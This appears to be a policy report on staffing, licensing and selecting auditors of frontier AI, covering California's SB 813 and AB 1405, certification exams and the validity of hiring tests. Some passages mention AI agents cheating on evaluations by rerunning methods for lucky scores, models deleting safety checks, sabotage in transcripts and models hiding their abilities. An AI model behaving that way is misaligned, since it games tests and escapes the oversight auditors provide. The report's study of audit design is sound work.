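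Current practice does little to avoid this. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where agents reran a method to get a lucky score. But it might miss tricks that it wouldn't recognise as cheating when it used them itself. Park's AI assistants and the shopping assistant they tested both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

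An auditor could use a model from a different company than the one being audited. That should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may still fail in the same cases. It also creates a confidentiality problem, since OpenAI is unlikely to want its raw transcripts on Anthropic's servers. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own secure machines. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker, but the auditor would not depend on the audited company for its tools.

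Human auditors with the same training also share blind spots. An AI auditor's blind spots are easier to measure, because researchers can plant known faults and run the same agent hundreds of times. The resulting miss rate applies only to faults like the planted ones, but most human auditors have no measured miss rate.

A second objection is that somebody has to check the AI's output, which may take as long as doing the work. How long it takes depends on what the AI reports. A person can confirm in minutes that a transcript shows a model deleting safety checks, but can confirm that 1,300 transcripts contain nothing else of interest only by searching them again. Checking a random sample is faster and works for common problems, but it is poor at catching rare ones. If one transcript in a thousand shows sabotage, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

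A person must also be accountable for the verdict. A regulator can question a person about what they checked and bar them from future audits, but neither measure means much for software. Accountability alone does not require a large workforce, because one person can sign for a great deal of work, as a partner in an accounting firm signs for a team of juniors. The partner's signature is meaningful, though, because the partner had time to examine the juniors' work and could refuse to sign. Someone given a thousand pages of AI analysis and a tight deadline has much less time to examine the work and much less freedom to refuse.

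### How many people would remain

The effect on staffing depends on the share of the work that AI can do and the time people need to check it. Let a be the share of human working hours that AI takes over, and let v be the hours of human review needed for each of those hours. People still do the remaining 1 − a themselves, and they spend av on review. As a share of the original workload:

human work remaining = (1 − a) + av

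If AI takes over 80% of the work and each automated hour needs six minutes of review, a is 0.8 and v is 0.1. The remaining human work is 0.2 + 0.08, or 28% of the original. The programme of 128 people would then need about 36 people. The next table shows the number of people needed for other values of a and v.

| Share automated (a) | 6 minutes of review per hour (v = 0.1) | 18 minutes (v = 0.3) | 30 minutes (v = 0.5) |
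|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 83 | 96 |
| 80% | 36 | 56 | 77 |
| 95% | 19 | 43 | 67 |

Review time matters more as AI does more of the work. Even if AI did all of it, people would still have to review the results, so human work would fall only to v. If a company's agents went from doing 80% of the work to 95%, but their output took 30 minutes to review instead of six, the company would employ more people than before.

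Nobody has measured v for a frontier audit, and the Hugging Face case shows that a measurement could be misleading. Assuming eight-hour days, the three investigators spent about 144 hours on site, while reading everything would have taken 65,000 hours. That gives a v of about 0.002, even if they spent all their time on review. But METR thought this was too little checking to catch all the errors. Park's auditors also reviewed quickly, by accepting most of what the AI gave them. A low v can mean that the AI's work is easy to check or that people have stopped checking it, and a planner should find out which before cutting staff.

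The formula also holds only if the amount of auditing stays the same. When tests take less work, people run more of them. If the whole workload grew by a factor of 3.6, the programme in the 28% example would need 128 people again. If only the automated part grew, by a factor of g, human work would be 0.2 + 0.08g of its original amount, and would return to its original level when the AI was doing ten times as much.

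Tenfold growth is quite plausible. The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods across all their runs, more than 50 times the number of human ideas. Agents also leave evaluators much longer records to read than chatbots do. In their introduction to *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write that evaluators already struggle with the volume, and that the tools they use to read these records need evaluating too. They also want evaluators to study how agents affect the people and institutions that use them, which would add work that is much harder to automate. Testing several agents on one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

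Auditing agents would require some extra staff. Practitioners who tried Park's system treated its agents as products that need maintenance and testing, and the formula omits the staff who would do this. Auditors could limit the workload by requesting only as many tests as they have time to check, but they would lose some of the coverage that made automation attractive.

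## Licensing auditors as a profession

A partner in an accounting firm can sign for a team's work partly because the state has licensed the partner and can revoke the licence. Some people want AI auditors to enter their profession the same way, through a recognised qualification they could lose for bad work.

One argument for licensing auditors is Hardwig's problem, that laypeople often can't tell good experts from bad ones. A qualification leaves that judgement to people equipped to make it. It also gives auditors more to lose, since a licensed accountant who reports too favourably on a client can be barred from practice. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on California's bill to register AI auditors, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence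 in AI.

The case for licensing is stronger when more auditors are needed. A small evaluation group can judge each recruit by reading their past work, but an inspectorate that has to hire a hundred strangers needs a quicker method, as does a hospital that hires one auditor every few years.

### What each kind of recognition tells a client

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes certification from accreditation, which people often confuse. Certification recognises a person's competence, usually after training and an examination. Accreditation traditionally recognises an organisation's competence, and an official body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service generally grants it, though some writers also use the word for people. A register only lists who offers a service and perhaps where to complain about them, and it may include both good and bad auditors. Any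 of the three becomes a licence once the law forbids people to work without it.

A client who relies only on a firm's accreditation, or only on an individual's certification, can be misled. An accredited firm may send its weakest staff, and a certified person may work for a firm that gets most of its income from the developer. The problem is worse in frontier audits because they need several kinds of specialist. A certificate in evaluating language models doesn't show whether the holder can judge advice on growing a pathogen, and only the firm can make sure that someone on the team is able to.

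### What practitioners want from a qualification

Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and her two co-authors work at the Center for Democracy and Technology. They interviewed 15 people with experience of outside audits, model evaluations, technical standards, or training and certification in AI assurance. AI assurance is a broad term for checking and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The researchers asked what assurance is for, what a professional industry of outside assessors could contribute, and what that industry would need to work well.

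The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply them. Most supported some form of certification or accreditation, but they differed on who should grant it, and some warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to improve audits. They were also divided over standards. A standard sets out what an auditor should cover, but some practitioners had found that using one could narrow the audit and its results.

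Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks. Every auditor would demonstrate some general skills, such as navigating a company's risk management, and then add modules for particular work. Auditors of AI in banking would take a different track from auditors of social media. Groves and colleagues also recommend government support for training, both general standards and standards for particular uses, and a professional culture with shared ethical norms. Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these views is, and people who train or certify auditors have an interest in certificates. The interviewees' disagreement is more informative, because they already work in the trade and still could not agree on what auditors should know.

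*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar, but only for audits of frontier developers. Its accreditation programme would have endorsements for specialties and tiered certifications, so that an auditor could qualify for simpler work before harder work. An organisation that lacked a specialty could subcontract or form a consortium.

The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an accreditation body that offered a tier for them today would be certifying auditors for work they cannot yet do.

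Under the proposal, the evaluator community would set up its own accreditation programme. People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI are among the paper's many contributors, and their organisations would be obvious early candidates for accreditation. That is normal in a young profession, but it could lead the founders to define competence by their own methods. The paper's main safeguard is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would follow the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The paper also recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, without which nobody could tell whether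 accredited auditors did better work than others.

### What California has enacted

California is the first US state to put much of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

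| | SB 813: designated IVOs | AB 1405: registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Who may qualify | A person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation that audits AI for others | A person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for others |
| Competence | The agency must consider risk assessment skills and whether staff have enough technical expertise | The audit team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills |
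| Independence | No control by the assessed party, and no payment that depends on the result | No interest likely to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work |
| Losing the status | The agency must write procedures for suspension and termination | Any violation is a ground for removal, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |
| Deadline in the law | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
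| Deadline in the governor's order | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

The earlier deadlines come from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, after the summer's incidents. The order doesn't mention AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors, so that ban should still begin on 1 January 2029. California may therefore have a working register for about 13 months before auditors have to join it. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for the first IVO.

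AB 1405 is a weak licensing law that requires auditors to register but not to pass an exam. From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" audit must be registered. A covered audit checks the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants supply contact details, any certificates they hold, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards they use and the basis for any claims of accuracy. The state then publishes this information with a warning that registration is not an endorsement.

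The duties that follow are more demanding. The auditor's report must state its scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in access, and the auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditing firm may not punish an employee who does so.

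An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. It also prevents a firm from assigning someone to audit a company that employed them in the past 12 months if they had an important part in the work under audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods in both directions. The lack of one after the audit matters more in this field because AI companies pay so well.

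Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and team competence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The accountants' code does require competence, but a board that specialises in company accounts has to decide whether an accountant has tested an AI model properly.

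SB 813 asks more of an applicant. An IVO must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, with documents that let the agency check them. It may take payment from a company it assesses, at reasonable market rates. The procedures for removing an IVO must consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements in applications or reports
- conflicts of interest
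- poor records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence

However, no developer has to hire an IVO. An older draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong incentive to have their models certified. If a model certified by a private body later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This is better for injured people but gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

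The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November 2026, recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organisations would turn state safety standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

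The legislature would have to enact these recommendations. If it did, a licence would become far more valuable than the present IVO designation, and a shortage of licensed organisations could delay every large developer in the state. Other states are behind California. Virginia's law, according to PolicyRisk, only orders a study of whether such a framework is feasible.

Neither California law provides for examining individual auditors, and accounts of the November report suggest its proposal wouldn't either. The state approves organisations and trusts them to choose good staff. An accountant's licence, by contrast, stays with the person when they change firms.

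### Two certificates that already exist

Private bodies do certify individuals. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. At the launch, candidates needed an existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or a licence as a public accountant. The exam had 90 multiple-choice questions and lasted two and a half hours. Nearly half of it covered the operation of AI systems, including data, development and security. About a third covered governance and risk, and the rest audit tools and techniques.

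The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate for AI governance professionals, with no entry requirement. Its 2025 syllabus covered the basics of AI, the relevant laws and standards, and how organisations should govern the development and use of AI. The exam was also multiple choice, with 100 questions in a little under three hours. The certificate covers governance rather than auditing, although an auditor of company practices would need much of the same knowledge.

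Both are reasonable tests of whether someone understands the vocabulary and the rules, and would be useful for the ordinary compliance work that Illinois will require from 2028. Neither requires a candidate to find problems in a model. ISACA's entry rule also favors people who are already auditors. A bank's technology auditor who had never tested a language model could take the exam and become certified, but an engineer who had spent three years building evaluations at METR would first have to qualify as another kind of auditor.

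### What an examination could test

Accountancy examinations test a large body of settled rules, such as how to recognise revenue and what evidence an audit opinion needs, and examiners mostly agree on the answers. AI auditing has far fewer settled rules. At the hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. The witness warned that a register without such standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The Chamber represents companies that would rather avoid new rules, but the literature partly supports its objection.

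Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits of system integration, which examine how an AI model works together with other software, its users and its surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or discussed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals came in more than 28 forms, including scorecards, simulations and mobile apps. A licensing examiner would therefore have trouble finding a standard method to test.

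Aviation has had far longer than AI to develop its auditing requirements. Davis and colleagues trace integration audits in aerospace back to the 1960s. These audits are now mandatory for all aircraft, and they require independent auditors, traceable procedures that follow a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would appear. Finding a system-wide fault, for example, requires testing the whole system. A licensing examination could cover all of these requirements.

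The review is weaker evidence about frontier auditing than about AI auditing in general. It covers only one type of audit, and the reviewers searched the databases in November 2024, before much of the work described earlier. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems made up only 29.3% of the collection, while healthcare applications made up 34.5%. The reviewers also excluded formal standards from two of the main standards bodies, partly because they could not access them, so they may have missed some settled knowledge. But none of this suggests that the field has since agreed on its methods. User persona sampling, which exposes hidden behaviour by making a model write as the user, was new in 2025, so an examination written in 2024 could not have included it.

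Some of an auditor's knowledge should last longer than that. Examiners could ask how much four successes in five tries prove, what a non-disclosure agreement must not prevent an auditor from reporting, why a low score might reflect a badly configured test, or what is missing from a proposed scope. Auditors who lack these skills do harm. But a candidate could answer every such question well and still miss a model that hides its abilities, so a pass should count as a minimum. Whether exam marks predict good audits is a separate question of predictive validity.

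A shared syllabus would also tend to give auditors the same blind spots. A licensing body could reduce this risk by examining candidates on evidence and reasoning while letting them choose their tools. It could also accept several kinds of training. Both choices would make the examination harder to mark.

A licence also doesn't prevent bad audits by competent people. Arthur Andersen had plenty of licensed accountants when it approved Enron's accounts. According to CalMatters, Saurous, of METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Passing an examination doesn't relieve that pressure. The threat of losing a licence might, but only if the licensing body inspects finished audits and sometimes acts on what it finds.

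### Who would be shut out

Research on other occupations gives good reason to worry that licensing would exclude good auditors. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They found that licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and left workers and consumers worse off on balance. A missed fault in frontier auditing could harm people far beyond the client, so better quality would be worth more than in most of those occupations. But frontier auditing also has so few practitioners that losing even ten good ones would hurt.

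Researchers with unusual backgrounds are the most likely to be excluded. Interpretability and evaluation are young fields, so a strong candidate may have come from physics or mathematics, or have no relevant degree. An entry rule like ISACA's would exclude many of these researchers, regardless of how well they could audit a model.

California's present laws shouldn't have this effect on research. Someone who probes a public chatbot and publishes the results doesn't need to register, because they aren't acting for a client or auditing compliance with state law. If METR audited whether a developer had followed the safety framework that California law requires the developer to publish, METR would probably have to register, but it wouldn't have to pass a test. However, the agency can adopt further professional standards of competence, so stricter entry rules may not need another vote.

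Fees could exclude people sooner than examinations do. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it. If fees had to raise $5 million a year, each business would pay $50,000 if 100 registered, or $5,000 if 1,000 did. Accenture could easily pay either amount, but $50,000 could keep a two-person research group out.

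Supporters of licensing reply that a licence can be provisional or limited in scope. A regulator could grant provisional licences to people with good published work while the examination is being developed. It could also license a biologist to assess only biological risks, much like the specialty endorsements that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. Junior doctors already work under limited licences and supervision.

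This answers most of the objection. It works less well for newcomers, who have no published record and may not have access to the models they would need to build one. Provisional licences also tend to become permanent, because a regulator that depends on a few auditors will be reluctant to fail them later. A fixed expiry date would help, as would a rule that provisional licence holders may not make up a majority of the people who write the examination.

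Licensing only the person who signs the audit would exclude even fewer people. Accounting firms already let unlicensed juniors work under a licensed partner. The programme in the worked estimate would need about 21 team leaders at any one time, out of 128 auditors. If only those 21 needed a licence, a talented physicist with no audit qualification could join a team immediately, and the regulator would have few enough candidates to examine each one's past work in detail. The licensed leader would still need enough technical knowledge to recognise when the physicist was wrong.

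## Which selection tests identify good auditors

A regulator with only 21 team leaders to license could read everything the candidates had published and still choose badly, because nobody has shown which parts of a candidate's record correlate with good audits. The regulator lacks evidence of predictive validity, the correlation between a selection test's scores and later performance in the job. A test with a validity of 0 works no better than a lottery, and one with a validity of 1 would rank every candidate correctly. Fellowships and evaluation groups already test thousands of applicants a year, but they have published very little about whether their tests work.

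### How four organisations choose people

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety research. Applicants for its January 2027 cohort began with written answers and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who passed on the empirical track, MATS's largest, then took one or two standard assessments of coding and of research taste (judgement about which questions are worth pursuing). The coding assessment takes three to five hours. MATS then passes applications to the mentors, who often add interviews and work tests (samples of the job). One mentor's test takes about 12 hours, according to MATS's advice to applicants.

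The Anthropic Fellows Program pays for four months of safety research under Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says it selects fellows through an application with a reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and finally a research discussion. It does not ask for a PhD or published papers, and says it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials".

METR's *Careers* describes a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a paid in-person trial of about two days, though not every candidate goes through every stage. An older METR page described the last stage as usually a trial of a few weeks. People with jobs can attend a shorter trial more easily, but METR sees less of each person's work.

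UK AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and short statement, then sets one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. British government departments normally have to hire through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, let AISI recruit a small number of specialists outside it, within agreed limits on the type of role. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI used several technical and behavioural interviews to reduce the risk of a bad choice.

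| Stage | MATS (empirical track) | Anthropic Fellows | METR | AISI (technical roles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Background, written answers, reasoning test | Application form | Varies by role | CV and short statement |
| Coding or technical test | 3–5 hours | Yes | Code screen, take-home tests | One or two assessments |
| Research task | Research-taste test; some mentors add more | Research discussion | None listed separately | Research interview for some roles |
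| Interview | Often, by mentors | Yes | Technical and behavioural | Two to four |
| Work trial | None listed | None listed | About two days, paid | None listed |
| References | Two, for select candidates | Checked at the start | None listed | None listed |

Only MATS gives an acceptance rate; the recruitment pages of Anthropic, METR and AISI do not. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of applicants. A low rate is weak evidence of good selection, since choosing 126 applicants at random would have produced the same rate.

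### What the same tests achieve in other jobs

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered most of the estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
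|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The two teams disagree mainly about a correction. An employer can measure later performance only in the people it hired. If it hired them on the test, they all have high scores, and a correlation among people who barely differ comes out too low. Statisticians adjust for this restricted range with a formula:

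corrected validity = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of employees' scores. If r is 0.3 and U is 1.5, the corrected validity is 0.43.

Sackett's team accepted the formula but objected to the values of U that earlier reviewers had used. In most of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees who were hired without the test, so their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. But the reviewers had applied a U from studies in which employers had used the test to hire. If the real U in the example was 1.1, the corrected validity should be 0.33 instead of 0.43. For work samples, Sackett's team also relied on a newer review with weaker results. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees' scores can vary much less than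 applicants' scores even when the employer never used the test, so leaving out the correction can also mislead.

Interviewers predict job performance much better when they use structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the answers are scored on a fixed scale. The validity figures come mostly from ordinary jobs, where supervisors' ratings were used to measure performance. Nobody has shown that they hold for people who look for faults in AI models. A validity between 0.2 and 0.4 is a reasonable assumption for planning.

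### What a better test is worth

Employers can choose better people by improving the test or by accepting a smaller share of applicants. A standard formula compares the two:

expected gain in performance = validity × mean standardized test score of those chosen

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the average applicant. With a validity of 0.4, choosing them gains 0.70 standard deviations over the average applicant, which puts the average recruit ahead of about 76% of applicants. With a validity of 0.2, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations, and the average recruit is ahead of only 64%.

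| Share accepted | Mean score of those chosen | Gain at validity 0.2 | Gain at validity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 5.7% (MATS, summer 2026) | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.07 |

An employer that accepted one applicant in a hundred with the weaker test would still do worse than one that accepted one in ten with the better test. An employer using a test with a validity of 0.2 would have to accept about one applicant in 1,700 to gain 0.70.

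By the same arithmetic, a government that wants a small elite would mostly hire people who are not exceptional. Suppose that "exceptional" means the top tenth of applicants in job performance, and that the government hires the top tenth on the test. About 27% of its recruits would be exceptional if the test had a validity of 0.4, and about 17% if it had a validity of 0.2. To get the five or six exceptional people who might lead a programme of 128 auditors, the government would have to hire roughly 20 people using the better test, or more than 30 using the weaker one. With either test, it would also unknowingly reject most of the exceptional applicants.

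### Why employers rely on people they know

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described extremely selective hiring, which MATS attributes to a shortage of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision and reject promising candidates who need more, even when there is money to pay them.

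The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. After that, they trusted recommendations from people whose judgement they already knew. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Some found three-month fellowships too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. These views are partly compatible, since a month may be enough to judge whether someone fits a team but not whether they can run a project. MATS also reports demand for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

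MATS presents the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative result. It also runs a fellowship that supplies the kind of reference its interviewees want. The interviewees may still be right, since an employer with only one available supervisor has good reason to avoid a risky hire.

But a trusted reference may mostly show who is already inside the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that the type of referee added almost nothing to reviewers' existing scores in predicting later performance. That comparison used the referee's workplace, not what the referee wrote, so a detailed reference could still be useful. Hiring through acquaintances also tends to produce teams with shared blind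 spots.

### Whether anyone has checked

The most detailed check of an AI safety fellowship is a set of 31 analyses of MATS applicants, which MATS (2026) has not put on its main website. The analyses are unsigned and read like working notes, so they deserve less weight than a published study. However, they compare selection scores with mentors' later ratings of the same people, which is rare.

The best-known result concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared three cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. The analysis concludes that the test predicts admission but not performance, and recommends dropping it or giving it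 less weight.

This is a reason to doubt the test, but the analysis doesn't correct for restricted range. That problem is worse than usual here because MATS admitted people on several qualities together, so a fellow with a poor coding score probably got in on some other strength. If a coding test and an unrelated second measure each have a validity of 0.3, and a programme takes the top 10% on the two combined, the coding test's correlation with performance falls to about 0.07 among those admitted. A cohort of 70 fellows is far too small to distinguish that from zero. The three correlations average about −0.09, so the test is unlikely to be highly predictive, but it may still be fairly good at screening out applicants who can't program.

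MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used coding scores, education and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' judgements to predict mentors' ratings. In its table, these predictors together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings. The accompanying text puts the share below 25% in every cohort, which contradicts the last two figures. The true share is probably lower than the table suggests, because a model with at least seven predictors, fitted to 55 to 67 people, would account for 10% or more of the variation by chance.

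Anthropic and OpenAI jointly gave some MATS applicants a five-hour engineering task, which the two companies had designed without reference to MATS's scoring. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between their task scores and their overall MATS application scores. This result is also weak evidence, because all 87 had already passed several stages of selection and the margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26.

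The mentors' ratings are a poor measure in any case. Mentors scored each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation. Mentors who liked a fellow's work tended to rate them higher on everything, and the standard evaluations that employers want may have the same problem. Publications are a more objective outcome, though someone can publish often without being good at auditing. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record predicted later publications.

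Even less is known about rejected applicants. The MATS ratings cover only fellows, and there appears to be no public study of what applicants rejected by any of the four organisations went on to achieve. Some may have become excellent auditors elsewhere, or left the field after several rejections.

Repeated rejections of the same applicant may not be independent judgements. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues of employers who screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. The same people can be rejected repeatedly, with clear racial disparities. AI safety groups that shared a coding test and a pool of referees could have the same effect on a smaller scale. MATS could learn something with little effort by comparing the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list with those who narrowly got in.

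### When AI does the take-home test

Take-home tests used to have the advantage of resembling the job, but applicants can now hand much of the work to an AI system. In 2026, 393 applicants to MATS took its research-taste test, and assessors flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, those 24 averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the 55 people whom assessors placed in the top category (64.4) and above those in the next category down (53.2).

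With AI help, the flagged applicants scored as well as the best candidates. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, but that shows only that they distrusted the applicants assessors had caught. Nobody knows how many others used AI undetected. If half of the variation in a test's scores came from AI help unrelated to ability, a validity of 0.33 would fall to about 0.23.

Written applications have the same weakness. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that an AI-text detector flagged at least one answer in 37% of 2,104 applications. A flag doesn't prove that AI wrote the answer, because the detector makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI only to edit.

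Organisations have responded differently. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a particular test allows it. AISI accepts AI as a support, provided that every example is true and comes from the applicant's own experience. (AISI may also use AI to summarise applications for its hiring staff, according to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, but people make every decision.)

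Banning AI also makes a test less like the job. When METR's investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in, they gave most of the reading to AI agents and then had to catch the agents' mistakes. A better work test would give every candidate a time limit, the same AI system, and some of that system's earlier output with errors planted in it. The assessors could then question each candidate face to face about the result. This takes more staff time than marking a take-home test, so it would suit the last 20 candidates better than the first 2,000.

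### Four qualities an auditor needs

Current tests measure technical skill more directly than other qualities. All four organisations test it, and METR can also watch candidates work during its trial. But the tests mostly ask candidates to build something, while an auditor often has to find what is wrong with something another person built.

Domain knowledge is easy to examine, and job knowledge tests have the second-highest validity in the revised table. None of the four describes a general examination in biology or security, which makes sense because most recruits don't need one. Mentors and the teams with specialist vacancies can test those who do. A small group with no biologist will struggle to judge its first one, but it could borrow an examiner from a university or another institute.

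UK AISI asks for scepticism in one of the job descriptions, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for the team that ran the sandbagging games. Research scientists there must "identify flawed arguments, and poke holes in safety claims". Selection has six stages, from CV review to a final interview with senior leaders. AISI doesn't say how it tests the ability to find flawed arguments, but the research interview seems the most likely place.

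In *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should*, Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2026) analysed 23,000 interview transcripts from many employers and found that interviews often strayed from the skills employers had listed as priorities. Interviewers tended to repeat topics instead of covering new ones, and they assessed technical ability less rigorously than soft skills.

A sceptical auditor must also be willing to clear a harmless model. Fellowships look for people who worry about AI risk. Such people may work harder and accept lower pay, but they may also be quicker to see danger in an ambiguous transcript. A test that only rewards finding faults would favour them even if they raised many false alarms, so tests should include some harmless models.

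Readiness to report bad news is the hardest to test, and none of the four organisations describes a test for it. A behavioural interviewer can ask about a time the candidate delivered an unwelcome finding, but most candidates know what the interviewer wants to hear. Commitment to AI safety doesn't guarantee it, since a committed researcher may still soften a finding to keep access to a developer's models.

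Assessors could put candidates under some of that pressure instead. A candidate would draft a short audit report, and an actor playing the developer's representative would then ask for changes, some to correct real errors and others to bury a serious result. A good auditor should make the corrections and refuse the other changes. An afternoon's test can't reproduce the fear of losing a major client, but it would identify candidates who give way at the first request.

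### A blind trial with planted faults

Real audits are a poor way to validate these tests because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Auditing games avoid this problem by using models with planted faults, and researchers could use the same models to test whether selection scores predict which faults each auditor finds.

Suppose a fellowship and two or three employers run the trial together. They give shortlisted applicants the usual coding tests, research tasks and structured interviews, then seal the scores. Every applicant in the trial then does the audits, including those the employers would normally reject, and the organisers pay them for their time. This avoids the restricted range that makes the MATS figures so hard to interpret.

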